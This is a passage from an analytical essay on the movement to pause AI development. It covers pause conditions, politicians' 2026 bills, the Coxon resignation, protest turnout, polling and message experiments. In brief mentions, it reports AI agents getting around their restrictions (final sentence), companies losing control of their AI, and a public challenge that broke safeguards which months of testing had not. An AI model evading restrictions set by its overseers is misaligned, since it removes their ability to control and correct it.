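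People may also dispute whether the sign has appeared. Sanders's office points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outgrows their safeguards. Each company decides for itself whether that has happened, with a great deal of money at stake. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Sanders wrote to the heads of the three companies in August 2026 and asked them to "stand by your words" and pause. He evidently thought their technology had already outgrown their safeguards.

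Supporters of conditional pauses can reply that governments should set the trigger well short of the danger and let an outside body decide when developers have reached it. Governments could also negotiate the treaty and set up the inspections now, so that a pause could begin within days of the trigger being reached. These steps answer much of the objection about disputes and some of the one about timing. But an earlier trigger means more false alarms, and if governments set it early enough, today's models will already have crossed it. The proposal then becomes an immediate pause, which is what Elmore wants. She compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and asks why anyone would object to stopping it first and perhaps restarting it later.

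People disagree about the risk partly because they disagree about how much warning to expect. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse a common argument against worrying about extinction, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Someone who expects clear chances to intervene will probably estimate a lower risk and see less need to stop now.

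### Why a low threshold makes a pause hard to lift

A low threshold makes it easier to justify starting a pause and harder to justify ending one. Someone who supports a pause because a 5 percent risk is intolerable should, to be consistent, want it to continue until the remaining risk is below 5 percent. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the wait would be:

| Baseline risk | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 1% |
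|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No pause | 7 years | 22 years |
| 60% | 2 years | 24 years | 39 years |
| 95% | 6 years | 28 years | 43 years |

With a threshold of 5 percent, a person who puts the baseline risk at 60 percent would lift the pause only about four years before someone who puts it at 95 percent. Lowering the threshold from 5 percent to 1 percent adds 15 years for both. The table shows when the risk would be low enough to lift the pause, but not whether such a long pause would do more good than harm.

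Developers would also have to convince others that the risk had fallen that far. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate, for instance, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. He expects governments to disagree with the council, because some would be more cautious than its members and others less. Governments might also care more about other dangers, such as mass unemployment.

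Even a well-informed council might be unable to give a low enough figure. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind a safety argument is wrong, and a 50 percent chance of extinction if it is wrong. That expert can't put the risk below 5 percent, however well the tests go. To get below 1 percent, the expert would have to be more than 98 percent sure of the theory.

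Good test results can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days.

PauseAI would allow stronger AI only if its safety "can be guaranteed". Read literally, this sets the acceptable risk at zero and makes the pause permanent. The pause can be temporary only if "guaranteed" means something weaker, such as a proof that covers the most dangerous behaviour or a risk small enough for experts to ignore.

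Another approach is to ask the council narrower questions. Governments could list technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and relax the limits once researchers had solved them. It is easier to agree that researchers have solved a particular problem than that the risk of extinction is 4 percent. But companies would then work on the listed problems, and might solve them all while an unlisted danger remained.

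Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its members would have achieved their purpose and could end it. Most of the treaties set out what happens if a country wants to leave early. He recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a state outside the agreement was about to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest-built large AI data centre took to construct.

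Under Finke's plan, limits that governments can't agree to extend would lapse. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the halt in force by refusing. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on developers should prefer MIRI's rule, since under Finke's a deadlock could let development resume without proof of safety. But a government might be more willing to sign an agreement it knew would expire. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

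### What politicians asked for in 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has gone further than most politicians. In March 2026 he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

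The bill's pause would end once a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is much easier to meet than MIRI's or PauseAI's because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

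In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly enough to include any AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to what most researchers call artificial general intelligence. The strongest models already match or beat people at many tasks, so a strict regulator might decide that the Act's permanent ban covers systems already on sale.

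Sanders and Casar give no probability of catastrophe. Sanders speaks of "potentially cataclysmic results", and Casar says superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Their announcement relies mainly on recent cases in which companies lost control of their AI, and on the possibility of someone using AI to develop a bioweapon that kills tens of millions of people. Elmore told Shapira that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had clearly affected Sanders, but the announcement doesn't repeat the book's claim that extinction is nearly certain.

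Their bill therefore combines a permanent ban with an argument that harm is possible. Unlike Stop AI, they don't claim that control will always be impossible. The ban may be permanent more because of Sanders's view of who should hold power. He says humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", an objection that would still apply if they learned to control AI.

In June, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for public ownership of AI because no other industry could "cause human demise" to the same degree, according to Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*. Public ownership would change who controls AI development without necessarily stopping it. In September he backed a pause. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) quotes him as wanting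 to make sure development does not outpace risk.

By then several Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could go rogue and wipe out humanity. The Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause* reports that El-Sayed cited similar concerns when he called the situation a "break glass moment". He gives no estimate of the risk in these reports. Saying that AI "could" wipe out humanity is true whether the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent, so voters with very different estimates can agree with him.

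Other leading Democrats were more cautious. Before Sanders announced his ban, Axios asked possible presidential candidates about his call for a pause (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the data centre moratorium bill in the House, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a position that requires no view on extinction.

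## Which message brings people into the movement

A senator can call for a ban without giving a probability. Campaign groups also have to persuade people to volunteer, and they disagree about whether it works better to warn of near-certain doom or of a moderate risk.

One prediction is that only a stark claim produces committed activists. Few people will spend their weekends campaigning against a danger that will probably come to nothing, but someone who thinks AI will almost surely kill their children has an obvious reason to. Elmore, by contrast, expects extreme urgency to put most people off and burn out many of those who stay. Her low threshold for supporting a pause would also admit people who doubt that extinction is likely or who worry more about jobs.

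People in AI safety worried about putting the public off before Elmore began her campaign. She told Shapira that when she first asked them why they didn't talk to the public, they said the idea was too weird and that "People bounce off it". They concluded that they should solve the problem themselves.

Both predictions could be right, because they concern different stages of recruitment. Suppose 100,000 people hear each message. If 5 percent believe the stark one and 4 percent of those believers join, the group gains 200 members. If 40 percent believe the moderate one but only 0.5 percent of those believers join, it also gains 200. The group's eventual size then depends heavily on how long members stay. A group that recruits 200 people a year will level off at 400 if half its members leave each year, and at 1,000 if a fifth do.

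All these percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The evidence consists of campaigners' impressions, crowd counts, interviews, polls and a few experiments.

### Recruits from the book

Some of the evidence for the stark message comes from Elmore herself. In mid-2026 she said she still heard every day about people who came to PauseAI US because they had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The group had promoted the book without help from MIRI, holding launch events in about four American cities, and Elmore was involved in four more abroad.

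So a book arguing that doom is nearly certain brings recruits to an organisation whose director argues from moderate risk. But Elmore gave no numbers, and she would rarely hear from readers the book had put off. She also didn't say what her recruits believed after reading it. Someone could be convinced by its explanation of how developers train AI, conclude that the risk was 20 percent, and join for that reason. The launch events may also have helped, since they gave new readers a group to join.

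If Elmore is also right that the book influenced Bernie Sanders, that influence may be its most important success, because a senator with a bill can do more for a pause than a thousand more protesters.

The book had a cooler reception on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Elmore was shocked that its members seemed more excited by critiques of the book than by the book itself. Shapira recalled the site's team replying that LessWrong exists to share new ideas, not to promote a book. That policy is reasonable for a forum, but the reception suggests that years of thinking about AI risk don't necessarily turn people into campaigners.

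### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's ten percent

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day (Hopkins 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*), and Axios later put the figure at over 110 million.

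Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent.

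Axios described the result as an online panic in which millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

This is the best evidence that a moderate figure can alarm people, but it is hard to attribute much of the alarm to the figure. The post with 110 million views was Coxon's, and the lines people shared from it contain no probability. The number wasn't new either. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent. In February, a PauseAI press release (2026) had quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. Russell's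 range starts at the same point as Hubinger's estimate but goes much higher, and it caused no comparable panic.

Hopkins thinks the endorsement from inside Anthropic mattered most. This is plausible, because an employee who says his company's product could kill everyone has little to gain by exaggerating, unless one accepts the theory that such warnings are marketing. But working at a lab can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and this didn't set off a similar reaction.

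Several other things were different in September 2026. Coxon had given up his job, Hubinger admitted that there was no plan, AI had become far more capable, and "kill all humans" is much harder to misunderstand than "really, really badly". Because these differences coincided, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Hubinger's post also shows that campaigners choose both which outcome to describe and how probable to call it. People arguing over doom tend to treat these as one choice. Hubinger described the worst possible outcome and gave it a fairly modest probability.

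### The Freeze AI walkout

Six weeks later, a new organisation called Irreplaceable tried to turn the alarm into a protest. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the group, which launched in August 2026. It called a national walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the walkout, opens its case with seven quotations. The first, from Hubinger, is the only one that gives a probability. Five of the seven are from current or former employees of Anthropic or OpenAI, and two are from senators. Below the quotations, the page accuses AI companies of destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. It lists eighteen partner groups, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

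Activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), but there seems to be no national count of participants. About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens joined the walkout at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City. If a typical site drew 25 to 60 people, the total across 50 sites would be 1,250 to 3,000, but this is only a rough guess because two sites are a poor sample. Irreplaceable's model was the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982.

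Two protests in San Francisco allow a crude before-and-after comparison. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post, protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen, the same as at the October walkout. After another month of publicity, and with a long list of partners, the crowd was not visibly larger in the city where the industry is centred. Both events took place on working days, which may have kept people away.

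Most of what reporters recorded at the walkout had little to do with extinction. In San Francisco, signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A SUNY Purchase student worried that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs, and another complained that people can no longer write a basic essay. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as the speakers' expected topics.

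Local reporters may have preferred quotes that their audience could relate to. Still, these reports fit Elmore's view that people with other worries will support a pause if campaigners welcome them. They don't show that citing a lower probability of extinction attracted anyone, because someone who comes to protest about water or essays may have no opinion on whether the risk is 10 percent or 90 percent.

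### Why people sign and march

From the start, the movement included people who did not expect an apocalypse. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, as one anonymous signatory put it.

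Few of these signatories expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down, while others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power, and unhealthy attachments to chatbots.

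Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. The study shows that experts who reject the near-certainty case can still support a pause. But signing a letter takes only a minute, so the study doesn't show that they will do anything further for it.

Marching takes more effort, and marchers have mixed motives too. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a newer group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI UK focuses on the dangers of future AI, while Pull the Plug campaigns against harm from current products. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that the environment was one of the most prominent concerns, with many people mentioning data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag that read "AI is the thief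 of everything".

Other marchers were more traditional. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how fast they were improving. When asked for his main concern, he mentioned Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. "I'm not a luddite," he said, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

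About 300 people were at the march at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. PauseAI UK said the two groups were equally represented at the march, so joining with people who had other worries roughly doubled the crowd. PauseAI's half was also several times larger than its summer protest, which the partnership alone doesn't explain.

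A broad coalition can include people whose concerns could be met without a pause. Someone who marches over water use might be satisfied by a data centre that uses less water, and someone who marches over copyright might be satisfied by a licensing deal. PauseAI UK is aware of this problem. It treats jobs and autonomous weapons both as serious issues and as ways to introduce people to the risk of extinction. It regards its name as a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI can't easily stop asking for a pause.

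### How fast the protests are growing

PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, though its director, Joseph Miller, has warned against taking the exact figure seriously. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in February would become about 710 by late November. PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far on 21 November, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at around 1,000. Mills writes for Auton AI News, a small specialist site, and no established news organisation appears to have confirmed the number, so it is uncertain.

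| Date in 2026 | Event | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug march, London | About 300 at peak | Transformer |
| Thursday 17 September | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October | Freeze AI walkout, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| Tuesday 20 October | Freeze AI walkout, SUNY Purchase | Dozens | News 12 Westchester |
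| Saturday 21 November | PauseAI rally, location not given | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| Saturday 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Mills |

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, organised the December march with Pull the Plug. The march combined demands for state control of AI with objections to the energy that data centres use. If the figures are right, PauseAI's rally for a moratorium drew more people than the march did two weeks later. That is weak evidence that a wider range of complaints doesn't always bring a bigger crowd, but the organisers, publicity and weather could each explain the difference.

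Miller attributes the growth of PauseAI UK mainly to improvements in AI, not to the wording of its message. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that more people will reach that point as AI improves. The group therefore tries to be easy to find when people become worried and to give them something to do, and doesn't regard persuading the public as its main job.

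He has also noticed that attendance depends heavily on how much work goes into organising a protest. The February 2025 protest was unusually small because he was busy with other things. If a few weeks of one person's time can change turnout that much, crowd sizes are poor evidence about which message works.

There are also fewer people doing the work than joining the crowds. Earlier in 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who helped behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Miller hopes for 10,000 who give five hours a month. Growing from 100 to 10,000 would take almost four years if the number doubled every seven months. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20 percent with the staff he had, and about 50 percent with a staff of ten.

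One German activist's story suggests that timing may matter as much as probability. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Ten or twelve years earlier, he had thought superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away, and he assumed that other people would deal with it. ChatGPT and, about two years ago, AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, made superintelligence suddenly seem close, and hardly anyone seemed interested in where it might lead. If a campaigner had told him years earlier that the risk was 95 percent, he might still not have joined, because he thought superintelligence was decades away.

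### Support in polls

Far more people worry about AI than have ever attended a protest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Elmore says 60 to 80 percent of the public support her group's positions, depending on the question.

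Seventy-three percent of American adults is almost 200 million people. Even if 3,000 people joined the October walkout, that is about one in 65,000 of them. Telling a pollster you are "somewhat concerned" takes a second and requires no commitment. At a PauseAI US conference in 2026, a local organiser described running a stall with a petition. People saw "AI" on the banner and asked whether the group was for or against it. When they heard it was against, many signed at once, without asking about probabilities. Signing a petition still takes much less commitment than joining.

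The Quinnipiac result suggests that campaigners no longer need to worry that mentioning extinction will make them seem weird to most Americans, nearly three-quarters of whom are already concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But someone who agrees that AI "could" threaten survival may still balk at being told that extinction is almost certain. The poll is therefore more encouraging for campaigners who present extinction as a serious risk than for those who present it as the expected result.

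Worry about extinction also competes with more familiar complaints. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before the September panic. Research by Social Change Lab, mentioned in Transformer's report on the London march, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

### Experiments on messages

A randomised experiment can test a message more directly, because the people who see it differ only by chance from those who don't. The most relevant one addresses the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If this were true, warnings about extinction would drive away the artists and nurses a broad movement needs.

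*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was greater to begin with.

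This is fairly strong evidence against the distraction theory, at least in the short time between reading a headline and answering a survey. A movement can apparently talk about extinction without making people care less about jobs or misinformation. But the experiments compared topics, without comparing a 10 percent risk of extinction with a near-certain one. They also measured only concern, so campaigners can't use them to determine which headline would bring the most people to a meeting.

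Research on climate change suggests that concern and effort can respond differently to the same message. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Material designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. The largest gains in belief and in support for climate policies were under 3 percent. The only outcome that took real effort was a tedious task that earned money to plant trees. None of the interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

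By analogy, a frightening post about AI that 110 million people see may still produce few volunteers. The comparison is imperfect, because AI is a different subject and a tedious task on a screen is not much like going on a march.

To settle the argument between Elmore and those who prefer the stark message, someone would have to show people one of the two messages at random, then count how many join and how many are still active a year later. Because joining is rare, the test would need a lot of people. If one message recruited 1 percent of those who saw it and the other 1.5 percent, the test would need about 7,700 people per message for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were ten times lower, it would need about 78,000. That is too many for most academic surveys, but a campaign group could reach that many by showing visitors to its website one of two sign-up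 pages.

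## How each claim affects credibility

Campaigners also need credibility with officials, journalists and researchers, most of whom will never join a protest. Someone who calls extinction nearly certain has more to prove than someone who calls it a ten percent risk, and more to explain if nothing happens. But a lower estimate can also arouse suspicion.

### Reactions to Stop AI's 99 percent

In October 2024, Stop AI dismayed some of its most likely supporters with a press release that put the chance of extinction above 99 percent. One of them, commenting on Ellen's LessWrong post about it, wrote "Respect for doing this" but asked Stop AI not to tie itself to the figure. The commenter warned that even its "natural supporters in PauseAI" would have to say they broadly agreed with the group but did not think extinction was certain.

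Stop AI gained little from the figure in return. Someone who would support a pause at a 5 percent risk of doom has reason to support one whether the risk is 10 percent or 99 percent. Even the group's case for a permanent ban rests on the claim that nobody can ever control AGI, not on a percentage.

Other commenters called the reasoning behind the figure crankery. Ellen had adapted that reasoning from the work of Forrest Landry, who wrote a book on metaphysics. The commenters complained about invented jargon, talk of proof without any mathematics, and essays broken into short lines like a poem. One quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who had read some of Landry's writing and thought "the entire scientific community" would probably consider it crankery.

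Ellen replied that the short lines make each claim easier to check, and that Christiano had misread the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. He said that calling an argument "science-babble" doesn't identify a mistake in it, and he asked his critics to point to a false premise or a faulty step. He also did not accept that a conclusion is wrong because it sounds extreme. His example was the CAP theorem, which states that a data store spread over many computers cannot always be consistent, available and tolerant of network failures at once. He said computer scientists fought over the theorem for a while and then had to accept it.

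Ellen is right that an odd style is not a logical error. But nobody has time to read every long argument for a startling conclusion, so people use style and reputation to decide which ones to study. Any specialist can check the CAP theorem's short proof, but one of Ellen's critics looked through a 134-page version of Landry's book and couldn't make sense of it. That explains, without refuting Landry, why a 99 percent figure based on his work persuaded so few researchers.

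Ellen conceded more about the press release, saying that Stop AI had written it quickly and should explain things more carefully next time. He also called asking people for their p(doom) "a lousy epistemic process" and preferred to examine their reasoning. He still defended the punchy style, because the release was a call to action for worried members of the public, not a paper. But researchers can read a press release too, and journalists often ask them what they think of it.

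Another commenter questioned whether a protest group needs wide approval, citing Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam thinks a disruptive group should aim for the few people who might join it, and that others who say they support the cause but hate the methods have already conceded what matters. This may be a good defence of blocking a door, but it doesn't defend the 99 percent figure, because people who reject the figure doubt what the group says about the danger rather than its methods.

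The figure may not help in court either. Stop AI planned to use the necessity defence, under which a person may break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this with mixed results. Ellen said the defendants would testify that they had acted to prevent imminent harms, "not just extinction risk". That was sensible, because a jury could accept his own argument and still find no emergency. The argument concerns failures that build up over a long and unknown period, and he thinks AGI within a year "makes no sense".

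### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares thinks timidity is the bigger mistake. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, a June 2025 essay, he argues that people who fear AI should say what they believe, even to politicians. He says listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously if you describe it as an obvious and serious danger than if you seem embarrassed to believe in it.

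Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity. Soares also mentions the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received before publication, some of it from former national security officials.

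The dinner shows that hedging can waste a meeting with someone who is already worried, but not that plain speaking persuades someone who isn't. An official who accepts an invitation to discuss AI risk is probably more worried than most. Endorsements have a similar bias, because people who dislike a book rarely endorse it. Some of the praise was also for a weaker claim than the one in the title. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose".

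Failures are harder to collect than successes. An official who finds a visitor's claim absurd will probably be polite in the meeting and then not reply to the next email, so the visitor may never learn why. To compare the two approaches fairly, someone would have to record the result of every meeting.

Soares's advice is also about candour, which is possible at any probability. A person who believes the risk is 10 percent can say so without apology, as Hubinger did. Claiming 95 percent instead would go against his advice, and so would believing 95 percent but saying 10 because it sounds more reasonable. His essay therefore supports Elmore's candour as much as Yudkowsky's.

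### False precision and the charge of softening

Critics can call a ten percent estimate falsely precise. A commenter on Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) objected to such figures, saying that ten years ago most machine learning researchers would have given neural networks less than a 10 percent chance of becoming as capable as they are now. The commenter concluded that nobody can usefully estimate the risk of extinction.

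If the reader remembers correctly, this is also a reason to distrust experts who say the risk is negligible. A campaigner can avoid much of the problem by stating a lower bound. Someone who puts the risk between 5 and 60 percent can't defend "10 percent" as an estimate, but can defend "at least 5 percent", which is all Elmore's argument requires.

A more serious accusation is that campaigners understate what they believe. One critic made it in reply to an essay that called for stopping AI through an indefinite global pause. The critic respected the author's openness, but thought "pretty much everyone" who asks for a mere pause is trying to "soft-pedal their true position for public palatability". The critic still wasn't persuaded by the essay, and took it as a proposal to dismantle the whole supply chain for computing power, which seemed impossible and might do lasting damage to technological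 progress.

Lukas Gloor's *AI pause can be the best course of action* is a good test of the accusation because it contains both a high estimate and a low threshold. Gloor gives his own estimate of 70 percent before arguing that a pause could be worthwhile at 5 percent, so careful readers won't mistake the lower number for his opinion. When someone objected that many sceptics would not grant even 5 percent, he replied that he hadn't meant to suggest they would. He added that among the people whose judgement he most respected, he could imagine estimates from about 15 to 90 percent, but probably none far below 5. If he were trying to make his views palatable to sceptics, he probably wouldn't have told them that their estimates fall outside the range he respects.

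Gloor argues from a 5 percent risk to show that his conclusion doesn't depend on his own estimate. Lawyers do the same when they argue that their client should win even on the other side's version of the facts. This is honest as long as they don't pretend to accept that version. Elmore also publishes an estimate far above her threshold, so the critic's "pretty much everyone" is too strong. However, two people can't show how common the practice is.

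The accusation is stronger when it concerns the length of a pause. Suppose someone who shares Gloor's 70 percent estimate wants the risk below 5 percent before development resumes, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The pause would need to last about 25 years. If they campaigned for a five-year pause without mentioning the other twenty, a minister who agreed to it would have good reason to feel deceived. Gloor offered five years only as an example.

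Campaigners can also soften their message by focusing on complaints about AI other than the risk of extinction. Somebody who spent about a year at PauseAI Global has described hoping that people recruited this way would later come to care about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.

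That organiser now thinks extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for allegedly breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction. This is one person's account, and the joint march in London in February 2026 had more success with a mixture of causes. But the account suggests that a group can be less honest by hiding its main worry and gain nothing from doing so.

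### When a model comes out and nothing terrible happens

Someone who replied to Gloor in June 2024 raised a different problem. In their scenario, a huge campaign tries to stop the release of GPT-5 because it might end humanity. The campaign fails, OpenAI releases the model, and nothing very bad happens. The same happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the idea of a pause has become "a laughing stock", and nobody listens. Someone else in the discussion agreed that timing matters.

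Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an uneventful release should damage a campaigner's credibility. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two views. On the campaigner's view, releasing the model has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and on the sceptic's view it has none. If the release causes no catastrophe, the probability that the campaigner was right becomes:

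(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *p*) + 1]

| Campaigner's forecast for each model | Belief in the campaigner before any release | After one uneventful release | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% | 49% | 46% |

Someone who forecasts a 95 percent chance of catastrophe from a release loses nearly all credibility the first time one goes well, while someone who forecasts 10 percent would lose as much only after about 28 uneventful releases. The 10 percent forecast already gave each release a 90 percent chance of going well. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent and that the listener is choosing between only two views, but the difference is too large to depend on those assumptions.

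An uneventful release damages a campaigner's credibility only if the forecast covered that model. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence. If GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, both they and the sceptic expected people to survive its release, so survival favours neither side. Even a campaigner who gave GPT-5 a 10 percent chance of being superintelligent, and superintelligence a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, was forecasting only a 9.5 percent risk from that release. An uneventful release would lower a listener's belief in that campaigner from 50 percent to 47.5 percent.

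This defence is legitimate, but a campaigner could abuse it by deciding after each release that the dangerous model must be the next one. To be fair to listeners, campaigners have to say beforehand which systems they mean. If they also predict when superintelligence will arrive, an uneventful decade should count against that prediction, even if it is weak evidence about what superintelligence would do. MIRI's reluctance to give firm dates protects its credibility from failed predictions, but also makes its claims harder to test.

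A few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against Ellen's 99 percent, because it applies to a very long period. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is only slightly easier to check. If the risk were exactly 10 percent over the decade and constant from year to year, one year without a catastrophe would lower a listener's confidence in the estimate from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent.

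Few members of the public will follow these distinctions. Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone, then sees a new chatbot released without incident, may reasonably feel misled, even if the speaker attached conditions to the claim. Campaigning against a particular model makes this misunderstanding more likely, because people assume the campaigners think that model is deadly. A campaigner who argues from moderate risk can prevent this by saying in advance, "This one will probably be fine, and the company still has no right to take the chance." The campaigner can repeat that statement after the release, though it isn't a stirring slogan.

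OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and the pause has not become a laughing stock. PauseAI's protests have grown, and most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because no campaign on the scale the commenter imagined tried to stop either model. The period was also not entirely uneventful. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions, and incidents like that may make people more worried even if nobody is hurt.

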